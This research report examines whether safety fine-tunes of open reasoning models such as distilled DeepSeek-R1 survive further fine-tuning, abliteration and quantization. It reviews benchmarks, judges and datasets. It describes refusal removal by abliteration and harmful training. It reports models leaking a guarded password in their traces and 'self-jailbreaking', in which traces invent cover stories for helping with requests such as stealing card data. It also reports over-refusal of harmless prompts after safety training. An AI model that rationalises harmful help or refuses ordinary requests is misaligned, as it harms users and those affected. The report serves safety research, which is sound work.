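# Whether the Safety Training of Open Reasoning Models Survives Later Modification

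## What is a safety fine-tune of an open reasoning model, and what can happen to it after release?

A safety fine-tune is extra training that teaches a finished language model to recognise and decline harmful requests. A company that serves its model over the internet can keep this training in place because users have no access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody can keep its safety training in place. People who download the model can train it further, compress it, or remove the safety behaviour. Experiments are needed to measure how much of that behaviour remains afterwards, and this has become harder since open models began to write out their reasoning.

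### Reasoning models, distillation and cheap fine-tuning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before its final answer. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write this as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and produces a thinking process T and an answer A. They add that reasoning models do not obviously differ in structure from earlier chat models, since developers generally build them by training a chat model further. Tools that alter a chat model's weights therefore tend to work on reasoning models too.

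DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025, is a well-documented example. Newer open models perform better, but its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains in detail how the company made it and its smaller versions. The full model is far too large for an ordinary computer, so DeepSeek also released six smaller ones, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. It made them by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. It trained existing models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 samples, most of them worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems.

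The training method was supervised fine-tuning. Given an input x and a target output y, training adjusts the model's weights so that each piece of y becomes more probable given x and the pieces before it. Formally, it lowers the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). A safety fine-tune can use the same procedure with different samples. Its dataset pairs harmful prompts with traces that identify the harm and answers that decline, and usually includes some harmless prompts that the model should answer.

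DeepSeek gave the large model some safety training. During reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good outputs, a scoring model rated the harmlessness of whole responses, including the reasoning trace. DeepSeek had trained this scoring model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The six small models skipped reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's breakdown of their 800,000 training samples has no safety category. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites two studies in which distilled reasoning models refused fewer harmful requests than the models they started from. The published safety fine-tunes are meant to correct this.

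Such attempts are affordable largely because of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model runs with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction holds 131,072, less than one per cent as many. A developer can distribute the correction as a small separate file or merge it into W permanently. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) applied LoRA to an 8-billion-weight distilled R1 model and describes fine-tuning at that size as feasible on a single graphics processor. A university group can therefore afford to add safety training to such a model, and others can afford to override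 it with further training.

### One request, followed through the trace and the answer

Suppose a user asks for help secretly reading a former partner's private messages. A model that reasons safely notes in its trace that the messages belong to someone who has not agreed to this, that the user wants to keep the access secret, and that helping would assist a stalker. It declines, and may offer to help the user secure their own accounts. A model without safe reasoning may treat the same request as a technical puzzle, comparing ways of getting in in its trace and explaining the most practical one in its answer.

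The trace and the answer can also fail separately. A trace may contain the entire method, followed by a note that using it would be illegal, and the answer may then be a polite refusal. Anyone who checks only the answer will count this as a success, although the user can often read the method in the trace. In other cases, the trace correctly identifies the harm but the model helps anyway.

*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) counted how often each combination occurs. The 70-billion-weight distilled R1 model, with no safety fine-tune, gave these results on WildJailbreak, a test set of jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded so as to get past a model's safety training:

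| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trace | 11.20% | 8.45% |
| Unsafe trace | 17.05% | 63.30% |

About 60 per cent of the safe answers followed an unsafe trace, so counting safe answers alone would have missed the unsafe reasoning behind most of them. Even safe traces ended in an unsafe answer about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for unsafe traces. *ReasoningShield* (2025) describes the same general pattern, in which an unsafe trace makes an unsafe answer more likely but the model sometimes recovers.

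In DeepSeek's own tests on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, R1 scored 58.0 per cent safe with the trace hidden and 35.0 per cent with it included. DeepSeek attributes the weak result to copyright requests, such as requests for song lyrics, so these figures probably overstate how dangerous R1 is. Adding the external filter from DeepSeek's online service raised the scores to 96.3 and 89.3 per cent, but downloaded copies of R1 don't include that filter.

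Deciding what makes a trace unsafe is difficult. Some cases are clear. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open reasoning model, describes a test in which the model had to guard a password. The model sometimes wrote the password in its trace while checking whether the user had guessed it. But a model may also consider a dangerous reading of a request in its trace before turning to a safe response, and *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) argues that one score for the whole trace can miss such a passage. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, labels the prompt, the trace and the answer separately and highlights the text that supports each label.

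It is also unclear how much safe-sounding reasoning affects the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models and found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal state at the first token of the trace to predict fairly well whether it would refuse. The classifier's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also found that sentences resembling safety deliberation had minimal influence on the final response. However, *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* found that making the 70-billion-weight model skip its trace raised its share of safe answers on WildJailbreak from 28.25 to 89.10 per cent. These findings are compatible, because writing a trace can change the answer even if the sentences in it that resemble safety deliberation have little effect. Safe reasoning is therefore worth measuring directly,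 but measuring it is a poor substitute for checking the answer.

### What people do to a model after release

Three kinds of modification are relevant to whether safety training survives. Further fine-tuning continues the model's training on new data. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress refusal without ordinary training. It usually does this by removing a direction in the model's internal activations that distinguishes refusing from complying. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits so the model needs less memory.

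The purpose of a modification matters as much as the technique. In benign fine-tuning, a developer trains a model on data such as medical notes or school mathematics to teach it a new skill, and may lose the safety behaviour without noticing. In harmful fine-tuning, someone trains the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests in order to remove that behaviour. People quantize models mostly to save money or to run them on a laptop, so any loss of safety is normally accidental. Abliteration is intended to suppress refusal. DeepSeek's report warns that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its built-in protections.

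Tamper resistance is how well safety behaviour holds when someone deliberately alters the weights or activations. Evidence about accidental damage does not show how tamper-resistant a fine-tune is. The fine-tune might keep almost all its safety behaviour through a month of training on customer-service transcripts, yet lose it the first time someone deliberately tries to remove it.

### What counts as surviving

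In this report, safety training survives a modification if the model still refuses harmful requests, still reasons safely in its trace, and still answers harmless requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains why the last condition is needed: a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any safety benchmark but be useless. A model that wrote gibberish after a modification would also score fairly well.

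The refusal rate is the share of test requests that a model declines. The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a judge marks as answered. The two rates may not add up to 100 per cent, because a response can be too vague or too off-topic to count as either.

The judge may be a person, but is usually a program. Early studies looked for stock refusal phrases at the start of a response. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy, since a response can avoid every such phrase and still contain nothing useful. Later studies train a dedicated classifier, as HarmBench's developers did, or ask a general-purpose language model for a verdict. StrongREJECT, which *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced, gives a language model a rubric instead. The judge records whether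 the response refuses, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2.

A refusal scores 0. A response that complies and is rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. A response that complies but has no substance scores close to 0, whereas a plain count of refusals would treat it like any other compliance. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applied this rubric to reasoning models but gave the judge only the prompt and the final answer, so its scores don't show whether the reasoning in the trace was safe.

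*XSTest* (2023) is the usual test of whether a model refuses harmless requests. It contains 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe counterparts made by small edits, such as a question about how to kill a person. Refusing a safe prompt is called over-refusal. The test includes unsafe prompts because a model that complies with everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

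Of the safety behaviors that may survive modification, safe reasoning is the one researchers can measure least reliably, because tests of reasoning traces are less well established. *ReasoningShield* found that existing moderation tools perform poorly on traces, which are long, exploratory and often self-contradictory.

### Why scores from different papers do not line up

If one paper reports a harmful compliance rate of 20 per cent after some modification and another reports 35 per cent, the difference may have nothing to do with the models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each measures its quantity accurately. Their medical analogy is a study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival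 under another. The equivalent here would be comparing one paper's results on plainly worded requests with another's on jailbreak prompts. Their framework excludes attacks through weights and fine-tuning, but neither condition depends on that exclusion.

Judges alone can produce a large gap. Mu ran six of them on the same responses from chat models and compared their verdicts with human labels. On a set of 400 responses, a judge called JADES agreed with the humans 92.3 per cent of the time, StrongREJECT's rubric 89.5 per cent and HarmBench's classifier 88.3 per cent. A second set contained no outright refusals, only ambiguous responses. There, more than a third of the responses that the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark counted as successful attacks were failures according to the human labels. (The ranking deserves some caution, because JADES's own developers built the first set.)

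Even the wording of the judge's instructions can change a model's measured harmful rate. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and gave them to a single judge model. The measured harmful rate of the chat model DeepSeek-V3 ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, although its responses never changed. Most of the variation came from copyright requests, where the rate moved by up to 39.6 percentage points. It moved by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and not at all for harassment. The safest and least safe of the six models ranked the same under every wording, while models in the middle often swapped ranks. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which wording was right.

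Fraser and colleagues varied the fine-tuning itself in ways that ought not to matter, rather than varying how a fixed model is measured. They trained two small chat models, one from the Llama family and one from Mistral, on two widely used collections of harmless instructions. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds and saved the model at five points during each run. Including a further experiment, they tested 150 fine-tuned versions on the 440 harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Harmfulness rose substantially above the starting model's level for every pairing of model and dataset, but the size of the rise was much less consistent. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained with the same data and settings scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests.

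Repeating the test on the same model also gave different results, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning than before. The cause is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At a temperature typical of ordinary use, a request to insult foreign students drew a rebuke from one fine-tuned model on one attempt and xenophobic abuse on another. Some responses counted as compliant were also harmless. For example, a fine-tuned Llama model answered a request for insults to use at a family dinner with an irrelevant remark about the economy, and the judge recorded the request as fulfilled.

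These were small chat models, so the exact spread may not carry over to reasoning models, whose long traces leave more room for chance. For both kinds of model, the seed could explain a difference of five or ten points between two defences if their developers trained and tested each one only once, but it could not explain a fall from nearly complete refusal to nearly none. Measurements before and after a modification within a single paper, with the same judge and requests, are much better evidence than any comparison between papers.

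## How much safety do these fine-tunes add before anyone changes them?

A modification can only remove safety that a model already has, and the distilled R1 models start with little. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested them on StrongREJECT's harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter model responded safely 36.4 per cent of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter model 50.5 per cent. Several groups have since published safety fine-tunes and tested them mostly on these same models, so the evidence here comes from reasoning models rather than chat models. The groups report large safety gains, but outside tests have often found smaller ones, and some of the tuned models also refuse many harmless requests.

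### How five groups made their training data

Jiang and colleagues built the SafeChain dataset from 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts, divided equally among plain harmful requests, jailbreak prompts and harmless counterparts of each. The 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 model answered every prompt five times, and the safety classifier Llama Guard checked the responses. They kept a prompt only if all five responses passed, and used one of the five as the training example. That left 40,000 examples, 22,112 of them with harmless prompts.

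Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *THINKSAFE* that this rule leaves the dataset with few of the prompts that the model often handles unsafely. If a response to a prompt passes with probability α, the prompt survives with probability α⁵. A prompt that the model handles safely nine times in ten has a 59 per cent chance of surviving, while one that it handles safely half the time has a 3 per cent chance.

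Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, wanted a much smaller set of better examples. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and kept 40,961 after removing duplicates and near-duplicates. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy. For each category, the group wrote a policy with an objective and rules for responding, based on the published policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They then gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with the matching policy, and it wrote a trace and an answer.

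GPT-4o graded the results on whether they were safe, whether the trace applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was coherent and fitted the answer. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 out of 10 on all three. To cut these to 1,000 without losing variety, the group repeatedly deleted the example with the highest value of pₛ × p_c, where pₛ is the share of the remaining examples from the same source and p_c is the share in the same category. An example from a source that supplies 20 per cent of the data, in a category that makes up 30 per cent, has a value of 0.06. The value is zero if either share is below average, which protects rare sources and categories from deletion.

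Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, also used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher but gave it no policies. They had noticed that R1, when given policies, sometimes assigned a harmful request to a less restricted category in its reasoning and then complied. So they chose requests that clearly deserved a refusal and instructed R1 to refuse when it found an obvious risk. They discarded responses without an explicit refusal, which left 10,000 examples with plain requests and 5,000 with jailbreak prompts.

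*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafePath, a method that needs no teacher. It trains the model to open its trace with "Let's think about safety first" when a prompt is harmful. The loss covers only this opening's eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and doesn't constrain the rest of the trace. Training the 8-billion-weight model took 1.5 minutes, compared with 461.7 minutes for SafeChain. The tuned model also repeats the phrase partway through a trace, on average 1.71 times per StrongREJECT request and more than eight times under a persistent automated jailbreak called PAIR.

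In ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues' method, the model writes its own safety training examples. A frozen copy of the model answers SafeChain's prompts, with an added note before each harmful one that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. Llama Guard filters out unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest without the note.

| Fine-tune | Who wrote the traces | Harmless prompts in the data | What the group released |
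|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | 70-billion-weight distilled R1 | 22,112 of 40,000 | Dataset |
| STAR-1 | DeepSeek-R1, following policies | None | Dataset and code |
| RealSafe-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, told to refuse | None | Weights |
| SafePath | Nobody; the opening is fixed | Mathematics problems, for the 8B model only | Model and code |
| ThinkSafe | The model in training | Yes, from SafeChain | Code, models and datasets |

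### What STAR-1 added, and what others found

Wang and colleagues trained five distilled R1 models on their 1,000 examples. Training the 8-billion-weight model took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors. The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard judged safe before and after training. WildChat's requests come from real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Model | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | WildChat | WildJailbreak | Average |
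|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.2 → 93.3 | 19.0 → 96.0 | 52.7 → 87.0 | 53.2 → 84.8 | 35.8 → 90.3 |
| 7B | 36.1 → 99.0 | 37.0 → 98.0 | 58.4 → 88.4 | 50.0 → 87.6 | 45.4 → 93.3 |
| 8B | 59.1 → 100.0 | 42.0 → 99.0 | 68.4 → 86.8 | 53.2 → 92.8 | 55.7 → 94.6 |
| 14B | 68.4 → 100.0 | 52.0 → 99.0 | 77.6 → 90.5 | 60.0 → 92.8 | 64.5 → 95.6 |
| 32B | 74.1 → 100.0 | 61.0 → 99.0 | 80.0 → 91.6 | 58.4 → 93.6 | 68.4 → 96.1 |

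The average gain was 40 percentage points. The smaller models gained the most because they started lowest, and all five ended above 90 per cent. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 96.1 per cent, compared with 88.0 per cent for the ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size, which had been safety-trained by its developer.

Careful selection of training examples seems to matter more than quantity. At 7 billion weights, training on 1,000 random SafeChain examples gave an average safety rate of 67.1 per cent, and training on all 40,000 gave 70.6. A thousand STAR-1 examples with middling grades gave 83.9, and the top-graded thousand gave 93.3. Part of STAR-1's lead over SafeChain may arise because more than half of a random SafeChain sample consists of harmless prompts, which leaves far fewer refusals to learn from. This doesn't affect the comparison between STAR-1's middling and top-graded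 examples.

The reasoning models' scores also depend on the traces. When Wang and colleagues trained on the answers alone, the 1.5-billion-weight model's average fell from 90.3 to 54.1 per cent and the 8-billion-weight model's from 94.6 to 89.5. Ordinary chat models did better without the traces. A 7-billion-weight Qwen chat model reached 97.5 per cent without them and 93.8 with them.

Two other groups have retrained models on STAR-1 data. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, measured a harmful compliance rate on StrongREJECT of 6.0 per cent for a 7-billion-weight model, fairly close to the original result, but 29.5 per cent for a 1.5-billion-weight model. Lee and colleagues measured 47.9 and 77.0 per cent for the same two sizes. They trained every method with LoRA, whereas *AdvChain* and the original STAR-1 study updated all the weights, which probably explains much of the difference.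 LoRA doesn't always fail, though, since Lee and colleagues' 8-billion-weight STAR-1 model complied with only 3.5 per cent of the requests.

The other fine-tunes vary more. SafeChain raised the 7-billion-weight model's StrongREJECT safety rate only from 36.4 to 53.4 per cent in its developers' own test, and it made Qwen3-4B, a newer reasoning model that was already fairly safe, less safe. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B complied with 8.3 per cent of StrongREJECT requests before SafeChain training and 41.2 per cent after it. Zhu and colleagues, using 1,000 SafeChain examples, saw a rise from 9.5 to 21.0 per cent. A likely explanation is that SafeChain's teacher was less safe than Qwen3-4B.

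RealSafe-R1 did very well in an outside test. Zhu and colleagues tested the released 7-billion-weight model and found 2.5 per cent harmful compliance on StrongREJECT and 4.8 per cent on WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts. SafePath's results are harder to reconcile. Jeung and colleagues report that it cut the 8-billion-weight model's harmfulness on StrongREJECT from 37.3 per cent to zero, but Lee and colleagues' LoRA version reduced it only from 54.0 to 51.4 per cent.

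### The loss of reasoning accuracy

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training reduces a model's reasoning ability. They trained two versions of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from a Qwen chat model. They trained one on 1,000 harmful SafeChain prompts with full traces, and the other on DirectRefusal, a set of 1,000 harmful prompts in which every trace is the same few words and every answer is an immediate refusal. Reasoning accuracy is the average over AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

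| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 40.76 |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4 | 63.40 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain data | 30.8 | 56.31 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 32.49 |

Fine-tuning on SafeChain data halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.09 percentage points. Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal data nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.91 points, which left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from.

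STAR-1 lowered reasoning scores far less. On average across five reasoning benchmarks, the four smaller models lost between 1.1 and 3.0 points, and the 32-billion-weight model gained 1.3. The number and type of prompts, the model size and the choice of benchmarks don't explain the difference. Both groups used 1,000 harmful prompts and no harmless ones, and both tested 32-billion-weight models. On the three benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used, the STAR-1 model's average fell only from 73.5 to 72.8 per cent.

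The missing reasoning best explains DirectRefusal's result, because scores also fell in other experiments that left out reasoning traces. Jiang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model on SafeChain's prompts with answers from the chat model GPT-3.5 and no traces. It became very safe, scoring 95.2 per cent on StrongREJECT, but its score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench fell from 39.3 to 14.5 per cent. When trained with SafeChain's traces, it scored 39.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench. Lee and colleagues removed the traces from their own refusals but kept them for harmless prompts, and Qwen3-4B's reasoning average fell from 77.2 to 57.8 per cent. Training on examples without reasoning apparently makes a model reason less in general.

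SafeChain's examples include traces, so its 7-point loss needs a different explanation. Huang and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the traces and the model being trained. When they repeated the experiment on the 32-billion-weight distilled R1 model, a close relative of the model that wrote SafeChain, GPQA accuracy fell by 1.01 points instead of 7.07. STAR-1's traces come from R1 itself, and Wang and colleagues trained only distilled R1 models on them. Huang and colleagues also used a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, five times as high as the one for STAR-1. Nobody has varied the trace match and the learning rate separately, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

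Training the distilled R1 model on SafeChain data did little harm to its reasoning, but lowered its harmful answers only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

Small changes in reasoning scores deserve little weight. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the STAR-1 model's fall from 73.3 to 66.7 per cent amounts to two problems in a single run. Lee and colleagues averaged eight attempts per problem and found that STAR-1 lowered the distilled R1 models' scores by 1.0 to 3.2 points. The 32-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 model's average rose from 69.65 to 70.32 per cent, but that average includes TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Without that test, the average falls by about one point. Overall, distilled R1 models that learn from full R1 traces lose roughly one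 to three points.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is often the larger cost. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested two of the fine-tunes in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, which is mainly about long documents. They measured over-refusal on XSTest's ordinary short prompts, however. The 7-billion-weight distilled R1 model refused 1.6 per cent of the harmless ones with no safety fine-tune, 41.2 per cent with SafePath and 36.4 per cent with STAR-1. Other groups' figures for the same starting model and test are very different:

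| Percentage refused | No fine-tune | SafeChain | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 | SafePath | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8.4 | – | – | 88.8 | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | 16.8 | 28.8 | 42.0 | 66.4 | – | – |
| Fu and colleagues | 1.6 | – | 36.4 | – | 41.2 | – |
| Lee and colleagues | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | – | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Zhu and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which may be why even their unmodified model scores 16.8 per cent. Lee and colleagues' low over-refusal figures for STAR-1 and SafePath come from the LoRA versions that also did little to stop harmful compliance. A fine-tune that barely changes a model will cause little over-refusal, so these figures are weak evidence about the published models.

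RealSafe-R1 is the extreme case. Its 7-billion-weight model fully refused 88.8 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts and 98.0 per cent of its unsafe ones, though Zhang and colleagues describe a "slight increase in refusals on safe inputs". A model that refuses both kinds at nearly the same rate has mostly learned to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. The larger versions distinguish between them better. The 32-billion-weight model fully refused 18.8 per cent of the harmless prompts and 81.0 per cent of the unsafe ones.

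Neither RealSafe-R1 nor STAR-1 includes harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite STAR-1's requests into similar but harmless ones, and kept 915 of them with suitable responses from R1. Training two models on STAR-1 plus these examples raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts they answered from 68.9 to 78.1 per cent, but lowered their average safety rate from 94.0 to 90.3 per cent.

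Zhu and colleagues got better results by changing the traces. Their 1,000 examples include 800 traces that start to go along with a harmful request before correcting course, and 200 that wrongly hesitate over a harmless request before helping. Their 7-billion-parameter model refused 18.0 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts, barely more than the unmodified model's 16.8 per cent, and complied with 2.0 per cent of StrongREJECT requests. Safety training can therefore work without causing heavy over-refusal.

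### Should a model learn from its own traces?

Lee and colleagues think the mismatch Huang and colleagues suspected is a general problem with using a different model as the teacher. Training on another model's traces teaches a student to refuse, but also to write like the teacher, and imitating the teacher's writing may disrupt reasoning habits the student needs for mathematics or programming.

They make the argument precise with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Let p be the student's distribution over responses to some prompt, α the probability that one of its responses passes the safety filter, and p⁺ its distribution over the responses that pass. For any distribution r that contains only passing responses,

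KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺).

The first term is unavoidable if the student is to give up unsafe responses. The second is zero only if r = p⁺, that is, if the student keeps its own safe responses in their original proportions.

Suppose a student gives an unsafe response half the time, a brief refusal 40 per cent of the time and a long refusal 10 per cent of the time. Training it to always refuse requires a KL divergence of at least log 2, or about 0.69, from the original student. Training on its own refusals keeps the four-to-one ratio of brief to long, so the divergence stays at that minimum. If a teacher instead writes four long refusals for every brief one, the divergence rises to about 1.52. The additional 0.83 comes from changing the mix of refusal lengths, which doesn't make the student safer.

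But the note telling the student to refuse can also change the proportions. Lee and colleagues prove that ThinkSafe's data stay closer to the student than a teacher's data do only if the distortion from the note is small enough relative to the teacher's. They also acknowledge that a smaller divergence does not guarantee better reasoning.

Their experiments mostly support the idea. ThinkSafe's examples were much more predictable to Qwen3-1.7B than STAR-1's, with a perplexity of 1.55 against 7.35. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-weight distilled R1 model trained on each other's traces. Both lost reasoning accuracy, Qwen3 by 22.6 points. A weaker teacher could explain Qwen3's loss but not the R1 model's, because Qwen3 was the stronger reasoner.

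These are ThinkSafe's main results on two 8-billion-weight models, with STAR-1 for comparison:

| Model | Harmful compliance, HarmBench (%) | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 | 38.4 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| with STAR-1 | 24.4 | 29.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| with ThinkSafe | 9.1 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 78.4 |
| Distilled R1-8B | 52.3 | 49.7 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
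| with STAR-1 | 21.3 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| with ThinkSafe | 27.1 | 21.2 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe was much safer than STAR-1 and refused fewer harmless prompts. The apparent improvement in reasoning is probably not real, because every method tested raised this model's GPQA score by 7 to 11 points, even SafePath, which trains only an opening phrase. On the distilled R1 model, ThinkSafe preserved reasoning and avoided over-refusal, but STAR-1 reduced harmful compliance more. The gap was widest on StrongREJECT, where the ThinkSafe version complied with 26.5 per cent of requests and the STAR-1 version with 3.5 per cent.

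ThinkSafe trains a model on its own responses. Lee and colleagues note that this method assumes the model retains some safety knowledge from earlier training, and the smallest distilled R1 model seems to have little. After ThinkSafe training, it still complied with 74.1 per cent of StrongREJECT requests, down from 82.1 per cent.

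## Does harmless further training make a safe model unsafe?

Harmless further training often makes a safe model unsafe, although the loss of refusal behaviour ranges from none to nearly all. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) established that training a chat model on general instructions can weaken its refusals even when the data contain nothing explicitly harmful. Researchers have since found similar losses in newer chat models and in reasoning models. They have hardly tested reasoning models that went through a safety fine-tune, so the evidence about those is mostly indirect.

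### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both as released and after an extra safety fine-tune on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. Both extra fine-tunes reduced harmful compliance to zero. The researchers then trained every version on harmless general instructions, either updating all the weights or using LoRA. The table gives harmful compliance rates in per cent.

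| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama + 256 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama + 10,000 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen + 256 | 0.0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
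| Qwen + 10,000 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

A perfect safety score before the harmless training poorly predicted the score after it. When training updated all the weights, the versions given 256 extra safety examples ended up less safe than those given none. The larger safety fine-tune helped Llama, but not Qwen, after 100 harmless examples. Training with LoRA reduced safety much less than updating all the weights, though the difference shrank as the harmless dataset grew.

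Some of these training runs reduced the model's general ability enough for a developer to notice. The released Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent after 100 examples. Qwen's fell only from 74.3 to 69.7 per cent, yet it still answered most harmful requests. Even when Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples they expected to interfere least with safety, every version of Llama complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

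### Self-jailbreaking in reasoning models

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied harmless training in mathematics or programming. They compared nine open reasoning models, of 0.6 to 32 billion weights, with the original models from which they were trained. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of StrongREJECT's 313 requests, while the reasoning models did so for between 60 and 95 per cent.

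The clearest case is s1.1-7B, whose developers trained Qwen's 7-billion-weight chat model on 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle problems with reasoning traces. It answered 80.2 per cent of the harmful requests. Training that doesn't imitate written traces can also produce this result, since the developers of another model in the study used only reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The distilled R1 models are less clear examples because their training data went beyond mathematics and programming.

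Yong and Bach had a judge model, GPT-5, rate each final answer from 1 to 5, and they counted anything above 1 as harmful. An answer can earn a 2 for vague guidance or a single useful detail, so the totals include some weak answers. Still, about 90 per cent of the s1.1-7B answers used in a later experiment scored 3, which means they gave an accurate outline with some specific details. Yong and Bach also limited traces to 500 tokens, whereas they allowed up to 8,000 in their reasoning tests.

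Many of the traces first acknowledge that a request is harmful and then give an excuse for helping. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, a model may assume that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the user did not say so. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model invents the kind of cover story that a user would normally have to supply. They sorted 100 such traces by hand into six types. The most common were assuming a benign motive, treating the request as hypothetical and pointing to a possible benefit of helping. The others involved educational purposes, fiction and legal exceptions.

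To count these cases, the researchers gave GPT-5 each trace as a list of sentences and asked it to mark any sentence in which the model rationalised helping with a request it had recognised as harmful. They checked GPT-5's marks against their own labels for 250 traces, containing nearly 8,300 sentences. By those labels, 93.9 per cent of the traces GPT-5 flagged contained self-jailbreaking, and GPT-5 found 93.0 per cent of the traces that did. By GPT-5's count, self-jailbreaking occurred in 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so the rest need some other explanation.

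The models didn't copy these excuses from their training data. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's 1,000 examples for common phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none.

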